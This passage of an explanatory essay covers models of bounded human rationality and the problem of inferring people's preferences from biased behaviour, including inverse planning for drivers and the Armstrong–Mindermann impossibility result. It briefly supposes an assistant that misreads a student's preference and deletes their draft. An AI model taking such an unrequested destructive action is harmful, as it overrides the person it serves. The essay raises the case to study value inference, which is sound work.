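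Suppose the driver skips the second look on the busy road too. The modeller could conclude that the penalty for a look is more than 3 points for this driver, which would make skipping it the best use of time again. The modeller can justify any omission or any amount of care by setting this penalty high or low enough.

Bates, Sims and Jacobs make this objection in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article. They support the general aim but say the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint", so the limits researchers assume for different mental abilities often have nothing in common. *The Bayesian boom* summarises a similar complaint by Bowers and Davis, who argue that modellers with enough freedom to choose people's prior beliefs and utilities can explain almost any behaviour as optimal. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* likewise identifies the choice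 of cost function as the critical point for models that weigh the value of a decision against the cost of deliberation.

The best reply is that a cost has to predict behaviour in tasks the modeller did not use to estimate it. If the driver skips a look that would save 3 points, the cost of looking must be more than 3 points. The driver should then also skip a look that would save 2 points at another junction, and the explanation is wrong if they don't.

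*A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* contains a prediction of this kind. People remember each item in a display less precisely when there are more items. The theory assumes that precision takes effort and that errors matter only for items that someone later has to recall. For each item, the person minimises:

chance of having to recall it × cost of an error + price of precision × precision

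In a simple version where the loss from an error is 1 ÷ precision, the best precision for an item is the square root of (the chance of needing it ÷ the penalty per unit of precision). With a penalty of 0.01, two equally likely items get a precision of 7.1 each, while eight get 3.5 each. The number of items matters only because it changes the chance of needing each one. So if the chance of needing an item stays the same, people should remember it just as precisely when other items are added. If all the items shared a fixed store, adding more would usually leave less of it for each.

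Some predictions of this approach have failed. Lieder and Griffiths report experiments in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and earned points for speed and accuracy. People gathered more evidence than the best trade-off between the two required, although psychologists often say that people decide too fast.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* that such failures are the reason to build optimal models. A mismatch between the model and a person's behaviour can reveal an unknown limit. Researchers add the limit to the model, derive new predictions and look for the next mismatch, much as astronomers after Newton learned from the gaps between predicted and observed orbits. This is a good defence if each new limit must also pass a test on other behaviour, because otherwise each revision just adds a parameter that fits the latest mismatch.

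Another objection is that finding good heuristics may itself be too hard. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the optimisation problem this approach leaves to evolution is intractable, meaning that solving it in general would take an unrealistic amount of time. Lieder and Griffiths already expect people's heuristics to fall short of the best ones, because learning and evolution have limits too. But the further those heuristics fall short, the less a modeller can predict about people's behaviour by calculating the best ones.

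### Acting on a faulty memory

Someone looking for a lost phone may check several places where it could not possibly be. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, use this example to introduce a model of people who act sensibly on beliefs that a faulty memory has distorted. At each step, the simulated person goes through three stages:

1. The latest observation enters memory, and some older memories may change or disappear.
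2. The person uses Bayes' rule to work out what is probably true, given what is left in memory.
3. The person chooses an action with the Boltzmann formula, using values calculated from those beliefs.

An agent with perfect memory can update yesterday's belief with today's observation. This does not work if the agent can forget, because it may have lost a memory that supported yesterday's belief. The model therefore recalculates the belief from the memories that remain.

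Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a small T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms at the top holds the reward, and the reward shrinks with every step. The forgetting rate is the probability that a stored sighting of the object disappears at each step. They trained a separate policy for each rate, so the simulated people plan around their own forgetfulness, like the sophisticated planner who avoids the donut store.

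With perfect memory, the simulated person glances at the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, the person stays to look several times. A single sighting has a 0.6⁴, or 13%, chance of lasting until a turn four steps away, but looking on three successive steps raises the chance that at least one sighting lasts to 23%. At a rate of 0.7, the person sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. When every memory disappears immediately, the person guesses without visiting the room. Zhu and colleagues specified only the forgetting; the extra looks, return trips and guessing all came from planning with it.

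An assistant that watches someone in the maze can infer their forgetting rate with a method called nested particle filtering. The assistant keeps a set of candidate rates and, for each rate, a set of possible memories. After each move, it updates the possible memories, works out the belief that each would produce, and calculates how likely someone with that belief would be to make the move. It then gives more weight to the rates and memories that made the move likely. If someone turns back just before the junction, for instance, a rate of 0.7 becomes more plausible and a rate of zero much less so. The computation needed for each update grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, whereas an exact calculation would soon become impossible.

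Zhu and colleagues tried this on simulated people, using eleven forgetting rates from 0 to 1. After 100 steps, the average estimate was within 0.009 of the true rate. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. But different rates can lead to similar moves. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling on 0.4.

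An assistant then had three options: do nothing, remind the person of what they saw for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. The assistant learned to leave people alone if their forgetting rate was 0.3 or lower. It gave many more reminders and directions at rates from 0.4 to 0.8, often just before the turn. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on directions, because these people would probably forget a reminder immediately.

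All of this took place in simulation, where the inference method was given the correct map, reward and kind of forgetting, and had to estimate only one number. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic behaviour. Real people may also misjudge how forgetful they are. Someone who trusts a poor memory would glance once, walk to the junction and guess, and the assistant has no policy for such a person.

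### Running out of time to think

In the Boltzmann model, an action's probability depends on its value but not on how hard that value is to work out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate the problem with a person in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. The person goes to the orange star when the route to it is easy to find, but goes to the blue star when that route is equally long and harder to find. The values are the same in both mazes, so the Boltzmann model predicts the same choice.

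Jacob and colleagues instead assume that people plan well but stop early. Each person has a budget, n, which is the number of planning steps they carry out before acting. The budget can change from one decision to the next, so the model gives each person or group a probability for every possible budget:

P(a | s) = Σ P(n) × P(a | s, planning stops after n steps)

The sum runs over all budgets and would be slow to calculate if the modeller had to plan from the beginning for each one. Jacob and colleagues therefore use planning methods that build each step on the last and can give an answer at any point, so planning for 20 steps also produces the answers for 1 to 19. The algorithm searches for the budget probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely and, when the rewards are unknown, estimates the rewards at the same time.

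They applied the method to three tasks, each with a different kind of budget. In the maze, the budget is how many moves ahead a person searches, so a small budget closely resembles a short horizon. The maze had five exits with different rewards, and five simulated people searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead.

The second task used recordings of 948 games in which a speaker described one of three colours and a listener had to pick it. Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. Suppose a listener who takes words literally would pick the right colour half the time after hearing "purple", because another colour is also purple, and 80% of the time after hearing "blue". A speaker with a budget of zero uses the usual name, "purple". A speaker who reasons for one round chooses each word in proportion to how often it would lead this listener to the right colour,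 and so says "blue" with probability 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62.

In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The researchers trained a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, using about 6 million moves by human players. They then used about 75,000 further moves to estimate the budgets of groups of players.

The table shows how often each model predicted the next move, or the colour that the speaker meant:

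| Task | Fixed budget | Other adjustable setting | Inferred budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze (simulated people) | 16% | 20% | 44% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.3% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 43.6% | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The other setting is β in the first two tasks, and in chess it is the one that controls how far a player's search departs from the moves the network first suggests.

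The large advantage in the maze is weak evidence about people, because the simulated people planned exactly as the model assumes. The alternatives were also easy to beat, since guessing at random among four directions would be right 25% of the time. With real players, the advantage almost disappeared. In the colour game, the inferred budget did slightly better than β when the researchers grouped players by skill and slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty. In chess, it did about half a percentage point better than a fixed budget and about two points better than the neural network without any search.

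The inferred budgets are more interesting than the predictions. In the colour game, players showed signs of reasoning about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and the least successful players seemed not to do it at all. In chess, budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. The method did not force this order, so it is some evidence that the budgets measure how much people think. However, Jacob and colleagues estimated a separate budget for each group. A stricter test would use fast games to estimate how budgets grow with time, then predict the moves in slow games.

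Such a budget also isn't fully resource-rational. The method infers how long people think but doesn't explain why they stop when they do, so it can't predict what they would do if mistakes had worse consequences.

### Planning with part of the scene

A person can also save effort by leaving things out of the problem. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call the simplified picture a construal and propose that people choose it according to its value:

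value of a construal = reward from its plan in the real world − number of objects in the construal

The person plans in a simplified picture of the world, called a construal, but carries out the plan in the real world. Someone moving a coffee table might leave the couch out of their construal, plan to pull the table smoothly backwards and fall over the couch. Leaving out the couch reduces the computation needed for planning but leads to a bad plan.

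Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to overtake. One car is directly ahead, another is in the passing lane and a third is parked beside the road. Suppose that a safe overtake is worth 100 points, and that failing to consider the car in the passing lane lowers the average result to 60:

| Cars in the construal | Reward from the plan | Cost | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
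| The car ahead | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| The car ahead and the one in the passing lane | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| All three | 100 | 3 | 97 |

The best construal leaves out the parked car, because including it would take effort without improving the plan.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea with people who steered a dot through mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include. The result held in a second experiment with 162 people, where the obstacles vanished after the first move, so people had to plan the whole route in advance.

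To test whether people simply notice whatever lies near their path, the researchers designed four mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible locations and chose which one had contained an obstacle. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and the model predicted which ones people uncovered and how long they looked.

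Two control experiments tested whether planning was the cause. In one, 88 people saw the same patterns for the same length of time but did a task that involved no planning. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. The construal model still helped to explain what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for what both control groups remembered. They also compared the model with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the path and how often a standard search algorithm would run into it. On all nine measures, removing the construal model from the combined analysis reduced the fit the most or second most of any predictor.

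These experiments partly answer the objection that modellers can choose the penalty for mental effort to suit the results. Ho and colleagues set the penalty for representing an obstacle at one step and registered their predictions before they collected the data. However, the experiments mostly measured what people noticed and remembered, rather than the mistakes they made by leaving something out.

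It is also unclear how people find a good construal. To calculate the model's predictions, Ho and colleagues made a plan for every combination of obstacles. Seven obstacles give 128 combinations, so this takes far more computation than making one plan with all seven. They present the model as a standard for judging construals and leave the question of how people reach them to later research.

### The driver who ignores ice

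People also notice or miss things out of habit. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a driver from North Dakota may have learned to watch for ice, while one from southern California may have learned to ignore it. They add such habits to the construal model:

P(construal) ∝ exp(value of the construal + bias)

bias = Σ weight of each kind of object × number of such objects in the construal

A positive weight draws the driver's attention to a kind of object, and a negative weight makes the driver likely to leave it out. With no bias, the overtaking driver would choose the construal with two cars 73% of the time and the one with all three 27%. A weight of −5 for parked cars would reduce the 27% to almost zero.

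The first tests used a small grid. The driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Each move subtracts a point or two. A car on ice has a 40% chance of slipping to one side.

In the main example, a driver who sees everything avoids both patches of ice. With a weight of −10 for ice, the driver crosses the first patch but avoids the second. With a weight of −100, the driver crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

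The rewards explain how one habit can lead to such different behaviour. Including a patch of ice lowers the score by 1 point, and a weight of −10 lowers it by another 10, so the driver tends to overlook ice unless noticing it would improve the plan by more than 11 points. An unsuspecting driver loses about 4 points on average to ice between two cones (0.4 × 10), but about 80 to ice between two parked cars, because a crash loses 100 points and forfeits the 100 for reaching the goal. A driver with a moderate bias therefore overlooks the ice between the cones but notices the ice between the cars. A weight of −100 raises the threshold to 101 points, so the driver overlooks both.

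*Attention-aware inverse planning* estimates the weights from the driver's route:

P(route | weights) = Σ P(construal | weights) × P(each action on the route | plan made with that construal)

The sum runs over all construals, and the last term is the product of the probabilities of all the actions. A route straight across the ice is likely only under construals that leave the ice out, so such a route is evidence for weights that make those construals likely. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded routes most probable.

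### Whether a reward could explain the same route

Standard inverse reinforcement learning would assume that the driver saw the ice and infer a reward that made crossing it worthwhile. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 100 routes by a simulated driver with weights of −10 for ice, 10 for cones and 0 for parked cars. They gave the standard method the true rewards and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice between cones, as well as β, the discount and the chance of a completely random action.

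Even the most flexible version could not reproduce the inattentive driver's behaviour. The inattentive driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often. The fitted driver mostly crossed the first and avoided the second, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A bonus makes ice more attractive, but a driver who receives it still plans for slipping, whereas the inattentive driver plans as if the road were dry.

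The comparison covers one scenario and a few kinds of reward. A method that could assign a separate reward to every action in every square would fit many more routes, but it would have no basis for predicting the driver's behaviour on a new road, where the bias against noticing ice still applies.

### Why the parked cars were harder

To test how well the method recovers biases, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver produced 125 routes across 25 scenarios. The estimated weights for ice and cones were close to the true ones over a wide range, but those for parked cars were much less accurate.

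This is because the penalty for hitting a parked car is so large. If overlooking the car would certainly cause a crash, including it in the construal improves the plan by about 200 points. A weight of −50 cannot outweigh that, so the driver notices the car and steers around it, just as a driver with a weight of 50 would. If the car is out of the way, both drivers can ignore it and still take the same route. In either case, we can infer almost nothing about the weight from the route. Hitting a cone loses the driver only 10 points, so a weight of −20 is enough to make the driver overlook the cone and hit it.

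A driver's ordinary behaviour may therefore reveal small bad habits more readily than dangerous ones. A habit of ignoring parked cars would show up only if it were strong enough to overcome the danger, or when the danger was moderate.

### From a grid to recorded traffic

The grid is small enough for a computer to calculate the best plan for every construal. For more realistic driving, the researchers used ten scenes from traffic recordings by Waymo, which operates self-driving cars. They chose scenes where the driver had to give way, merge or change lanes. A neural network, already trained to drive in a simulator, controlled one car, and the others followed their recorded paths.

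To represent a construal, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the network. In a motorway scene, when only the vehicle ahead was visible, the network drove around it, almost as it did when all the vehicles were visible. When only a vehicle behind was visible, the network drove straight towards its destination and crashed. The researchers ran each of the 166 construals 40 times to estimate its value.

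The biases in this test affected how much attention a simulated driver paid to a vehicle, depending on how far it was from the direction of travel, how much its heading differed from the driver's, and whether it was getting closer. The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different weights on these three factors, and each driver produced 80 nine-second routes, or about 12 minutes of driving. The method recovered all three weights reliably. In a separate check with 30 sets of weights and between 1.5 and 75 minutes of driving, the error stopped falling at around 12 minutes.

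Twelve minutes would be short enough for a driver-assistance system to learn a driver's habits on one trip, but the figure comes from ideal conditions. The scenes were real, but the drivers were simulated and chose construals exactly as the method assumed. Their biases came from a list of three that the researchers had written. The method was also given the correct reward, so it did not have to distinguish drivers in a hurry from inattentive ones. Real drivers would probably require more data, and Banerjee and colleagues name tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

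Limiting each construal to one vehicle kept the calculation manageable. A scene with 15 other vehicles has 15 such construals, but it would have 32,767 construals if the driver could attend to any combination of vehicles. With this limit, the model cannot represent even an overtaking driver, who has to consider both the car ahead and the one in the passing lane.

Each simulated driver also keeps the same construal for the whole route. A model that fixes the construal for nine seconds can't represent a driver who sees a motorcycle, checks the other direction and forgets the motorcycle, because that driver's construal changes within about two seconds. Ho and colleagues had already developed a version of their model in which people revise the construal as they plan and are penalised only for the objects they add, but attention-aware inverse planning does not yet include it.

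## Telling a bias from a preference

Banerjee and colleagues could recover their simulated drivers' inattention because they gave their method the drivers' true rewards. A car watching an unfamiliar driver has to infer both what the driver wants and how the driver plans from behaviour alone, and many combinations of the two fit the behaviour equally well.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But the same behaviour fits someone who enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant that inferred this preference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

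### A distortion that looks exactly like a taste

One of the biases that Chan and colleagues simulate changes each reward r before the person plans with it:

f(r) = log(1 + r) for gains

f(r) = −c × log(1 + |r|) for losses

Suppose c = 2, and someone can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 20 points or losing 10. The gamble gains 5 points on average. After the distortion, the gain counts as 3.04 and the loss as −4.80, so the gamble seems to lose 0.88 on average and the person turns it down.

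A second person has no bias but actually values those two outcomes at 3.04 and −4.80. This person also turns the gamble down. The two behave identically in every task, because the Bellman update for the first contains f(r) wherever the update for the second contains the true reward. An assistant can't tell them apart by watching them for longer, yet it should accept the gamble for the first and decline it for the second. If the assistant knew f, it could undo the distortion, but it can't learn f from behaviour alone.

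Some biases are harder to mistake for preferences. Prospect theory's probability weights can't be moved into the rewards this way, and none of the bonuses that Banerjee and colleagues fitted could reproduce the behaviour of the driver who ignored ice. But if the reward function can take any form, some reward function will always fit the behaviour.

### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for an observer who knows how the world works and what the person would do in every state, and so has nothing left to learn from behaviour. A pair of planner D and reward function R fits the person's policy π if D(R) = π.

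By the theorem, any reward function fits the observed policy π when paired with a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to let D be the planner that ignores its reward and always returns π.

Take the driver who pulls out in front of fast cars and waits for slow vans. All of these pairs produce exactly that behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
| --- | --- |
| Plans well but misjudges fast cars | Dislikes crashes and delay |
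| Ignores the reward and always follows this policy | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this driver does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever this driver does, 0 for anything else |
| The misjudging planner with its goal reversed | Likes crashes and delay |

The last row works for any person. Define the reversed planner, −D, as the one that does with R what D would do with −R. Then:

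(−D)(−R) = D(R) = π

So someone who pursues a goal fairly well is indistinguishable from someone who wants the opposite and is terrible at getting it.

A machine that has to act for the person can't guarantee a small loss either. Let R be the reward function for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and call the gap M. Any policy the machine follows falls short of the best by some amount under R. Under −R it falls short by the rest of M, because reversing the reward turns the worst policy into the best. One of these losses must be at least M ÷ 2, so for every policy there is a reward function, consistent with all the behaviour, under which the machine's loss is at least half the largest possible.

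### Ambiguity that more tasks can remove

Even when the planner is known, different rewards can produce the same behaviour. In the gym example, the naive hyperbolic discounter bought a membership because the whole plan looked worth 1 from home, then left without exercising because exercise looked worth −1 at the gym. The same planner would behave the same way with rewards of 1 for buying a membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits afterwards, because buying would still look worth 1 from home and exercise would still look worth −1 at the gym.

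Without discounting, exercising is easily the best plan under the original rewards, with a total of −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so the person with those rewards gives in to temptation by not exercising. The person with the new rewards likes buying memberships and should buy one and go home, since that earns 1 and exercising as well would reduce the total to 0.

Skalse and Abate prove that such a twin exists for any reward function in nearly every task that must end within a fixed number of steps. The only condition is that the observer wants to plan with a discount that differs from the person's over the first step. Even unlimited data from the task would not help, but data from another task could. For example, offering the benefits without the exercise would quickly show whether the person wants them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work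 showing that data from several environments leaves less ambiguity about the reward than data from one.

No number of tasks can remove the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the person's policy already covers all of them. An observer who sees the person accept the benefits can still conclude that the person hates the benefits and plans in a way that brings about what they hate.

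### Whether simplicity can choose

Most of these explanations look absurd, and scientists normally reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simplicity doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the driver's policy takes 10,000 bits. Any planner and reward that fit the policy will produce it when the planner is applied to the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than that. A planner that ignores its reward and returns the policy may add only 20 bits, which puts it close to the minimum. Reversing both a planner and its reward also takes very little code, so the true pair and its opposite have almost the same length.

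The other half of the argument is that the true pair is much longer than the minimum. This half is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They note that a realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour.

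These are good reasons to think the true pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. If people act by combining wants with a flawed way of planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those two parts. The true pair would then be among the shortest pairs, and the planner that ignores its reward would be slightly longer, because its stored policy would contain the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence doesn't rule this out.

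It would still leave the reversed pair. A common rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit advantage would make the true pair about a thousand times as likely as its opposite. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and changing the language can easily add or remove ten bits. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could even design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. If an observer relies on such small differences, their conclusion about whether the driver wants to crash depends on the choice of language.

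Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Penalising complexity only in the planner favours one that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and penalising it only in the reward favours a reward of zero.

The argument may seem to prove too much, since physicists also divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions. They could describe the universe with empty starting conditions and a "law" that lists every event. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that if two physical theories will always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. The choice does matter for preferences, because a machine that pursues R will do the opposite of one that pursues −R. This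 reply is incomplete, because people also use physical laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and they can't do that with a list of events. But it explains why perfect prediction, which would satisfy many scientists, isn't enough for an assistant.

There may also be no single true reward to find. Butlin notes in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that people value things in many different ways. Someone who smokes and wants to stop values cigarettes in one way and health in another. Calling the smoking a bias means deciding that the wish to stop counts for more, and we can't decide that by comparing program lengths.

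### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A machine would need some of these assumptions too.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help tell a bias from a preference. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and expect to win because she has worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. She calls in both cases, but her decision depends on the cards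 in the first and on Bob's manner in the second.

An observer could read a computer program's code to find out whether its behaviour reflects a bias or a preference, but to do the same for Alice, they would have to know what the activity in her brain represents. Simpler measurements may be enough for some biases. For example, Robbins and colleagues used eye tracking in a simulator to record whether drivers had looked at a motorcycle before pulling out, which is better evidence of their attention than the manoeuvre alone.

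*Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a robot that changes the person's attention instead of measuring it. After a first set of demonstrations, the robot asks for more and tells the person which features to attend to. The method then fits one reward function to both sets. For the second set, it assumes a high rationality parameter for the features the robot named and a low one for the others. If someone starts keeping a mug away from a laptop only when asked to watch the distance, the method can attribute the earlier carelessness to inattention. But the request may also change the person's preference, if they take it as a hint that distance matters more than they thought.

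Comparing several people also requires an assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models each person as following the true reward plus a personal error. Suppose three drivers behave as if the weight they put on a safe distance were 3, 4 and 5. The true weight could be 4, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or equally 6, with errors of −3, −2 and −1. Choosing 4 requires an assumption, such as that the errors average to zero, which would be wrong if all three drivers shared a bias.

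### Three assumptions for learning a planner

Shah and colleagues wanted to learn people's biases from data without listing them in advance. They knew this was impossible without any assumptions, so they looked for assumptions weak enough not to specify the kind of bias.

They assume throughout that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This is imprecise. As Shah explained in an interview with Filan (2020), a planner with a separate rule for every task is technically still one planner, so the assumption must also require the planner to be reasonably simple. In practice, the code uses one neural network for all the tasks. Even then, the reversed pair fits, because it reverses the planner in every task.

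To exclude the reversed pair, Shah and colleagues further assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. With the second assumption, the observer can learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer the rewards in the others. Reddy and colleagues had used known goals in much the same way to infer what people believed about the controls of a game.

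It is hard to set up known rewards outside a simulation. An experimenter can pay people, but $200 may not be worth twice as much to someone as $100. Filan suggests paying in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of the prize and should be twice as good. This works for someone who maximises expected value. Under prospect theory, however, people distort small probabilities, so the method assumes away a bias that the experimenter might want to measure.

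### Five biases in 8,000 grids

The researchers tested both approaches on simulated people who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid had a positive or negative reward, and a move could slip sideways. There were six kinds of people. One kind had no bias, and the other five each had one: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, overestimating the chance that a move would succeed, or underestimating it. Each kind came in versions with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve in total.

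The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because the network is differentiable, an algorithm can work backwards from an error in the predicted policy to adjust either the planner or the rewards.

Each method had 8,000 demonstrations from one kind of simulated person:

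- With some known rewards, the algorithm trained the planner on 7,000 demonstrations whose rewards it knew. It then froze the planner and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.
- With no known rewards, the algorithm first trained the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

In the second method, only the starting point keeps the planner close to optimal. Filan asked why the method didn't include a penalty for moving away from that starting point, and Shah agreed that this would probably have been better.

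For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate either optimal or Boltzmann choices, and then inferred rewards without letting the planner adapt. They also tried an exact planner, which computed the Bellman updates directly in a slightly softened form. To score each method, they planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. The appendix lists the results for all twelve simulated people, which average out as follows:

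| Planner used to infer rewards | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choices | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helps, but that the benefit is "dwarfed" by what is lost when a network replaces an exact planner. They base this on the simulated person with no bias and no noise. For that person, the exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that had some known rewards and 86.2% for the one that had none. (The appendix gives 88.5% for the second method as they describe it, and 86.2% for a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in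 turns.)

The full results don't support such a general conclusion. Over all twelve simulated people, the exact planner did worse than both learned planners. It was about 9 percentage points better without noise and about 40 points worse with it. For an unbiased person with Boltzmann noise, it earned only 8.7%, probably because it treated random moves as deliberate and so inferred rewards that would explain them. An exact planner that modelled the right amount of noise might have beaten everything else, as Shah suggested to Filan, but the comparison doesn't include one.

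The appendix also weakens the case that the networks learned biases. Without noise, both learned planners did about as well as the network that assumed optimal choices. The exact planner ignored all five biases and still earned at least 96% for four of them, and 87.5% for the short horizon. Shah told Filan that success in these grids depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased person who eventually reaches that square still reveals it, so the test could barely detect whether a method had accounted for the bias.

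The clearest gain was for noisy hyperbolic discounters. The network with some known rewards earned about 99% for them, while the one that assumed Boltzmann choices earned 75% to 77%. The network without known rewards did no better than the Boltzmann one. Known rewards did not help for noisy overconfident people. The network that had them earned 79%, compared with 84% for the one that assumed Boltzmann choices and 86% for the one that learned from a near-optimal start. Learning a bias can therefore help, but the gains were large only for hyperbolic discounting, and only when the researchers supplied some of the rewards.

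### Good predictions from meaningless rewards

Shah and colleagues also trained the planner and the rewards together without the near-optimal start. The inferred rewards earned 2.6% for every one of the twelve simulated people, about what random rewards would earn. The identical scores suggest that all the information about their behaviour had gone into the planner and none into the rewards.

Yet the version with meaningless rewards was the best at predicting behaviour. The researchers kept the rewards the same, moved the walls and had each method predict the person's actions. For the unbiased person without noise, it predicted 72% of actions correctly. The learned planner that started near optimal predicted 64%, and the exact planner, whose inferred rewards were almost perfect, predicted 26%. With five possible actions, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

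The ranking by prediction was thus nearly the reverse of the ranking by reward. A designer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that learned nothing about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a perfect prediction could come with any reward, and here ordinary training produced such a solution unintentionally.

### What became of learned planners

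By 2020 Shah was less optimistic about the approach. He told Filan he mostly agreed with the case for the Boltzmann model, which gives every action some probability and makes better actions more likely, but he still expected it to treat consistent errors as preferences. In 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cited the 2019 study as the example of learning the planner from data, and noted its practical difficulties.

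Several recent methods again use planners that researchers write by hand. Zandonati and colleagues infer goals as short Python programs and test each program with an explicit planner that allows for random error. Banerjee and colleagues specify by hand how attention can go wrong. This approach provides the missing assumption but excludes any bias that the researchers did not think of.

Shah and colleagues expected progress in differentiable planners to make their approach practical. Better networks would reduce the approximation error, which caused a loss of about 10 points in the noise-free grids. But the method would still need known rewards or near-optimal behaviour, and a more flexible network could more easily learn the whole policy itself, leaving the inferred rewards meaningless.

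### Models trained on millions of human choices

Large datasets of human choices offer another way to learn how people decide. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data more accurately than established psychological models did. Its predictions also remained accurate after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

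A model this accurate must reproduce many biases in some form, but it models only the policy. It gives the probability of each choice without separating the preferences from the mistakes behind it. Even a flawless Centaur would give an observer no more than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes they have.

The experiments may be more useful than the model for this purpose. In many of them, participants earn points or money, so the researchers know roughly what the participants were trying to get. Shah and colleagues' first algorithm learns a planner from this kind of data. Someone could train a planner on thousands of such tasks and use it to infer rewards where nobody knows them.

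This would still require people to plan at a junction as they do in a laboratory game. Shah and colleagues assume that people use the same planner across tasks, but they consider this a strong assumption even for everyday tasks, because people may have different rules of thumb for each one. Psychology experiments also tend to use short tasks with few options, whereas a driver's biases depend on speed, visibility and habit.

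General language models could supply the shared assumptions people use to interpret each other. These models have learned from a large amount of writing in which people describe what others wanted and how they went wrong. An assistant could ask such a model whether the student who missed the deadline probably enjoys working at night.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models predicted that people choosing between gambles would maximise average payoffs more often than people really do. But when the models inferred preferences from somebody's choices, their answers correlated strongly with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others are rational.

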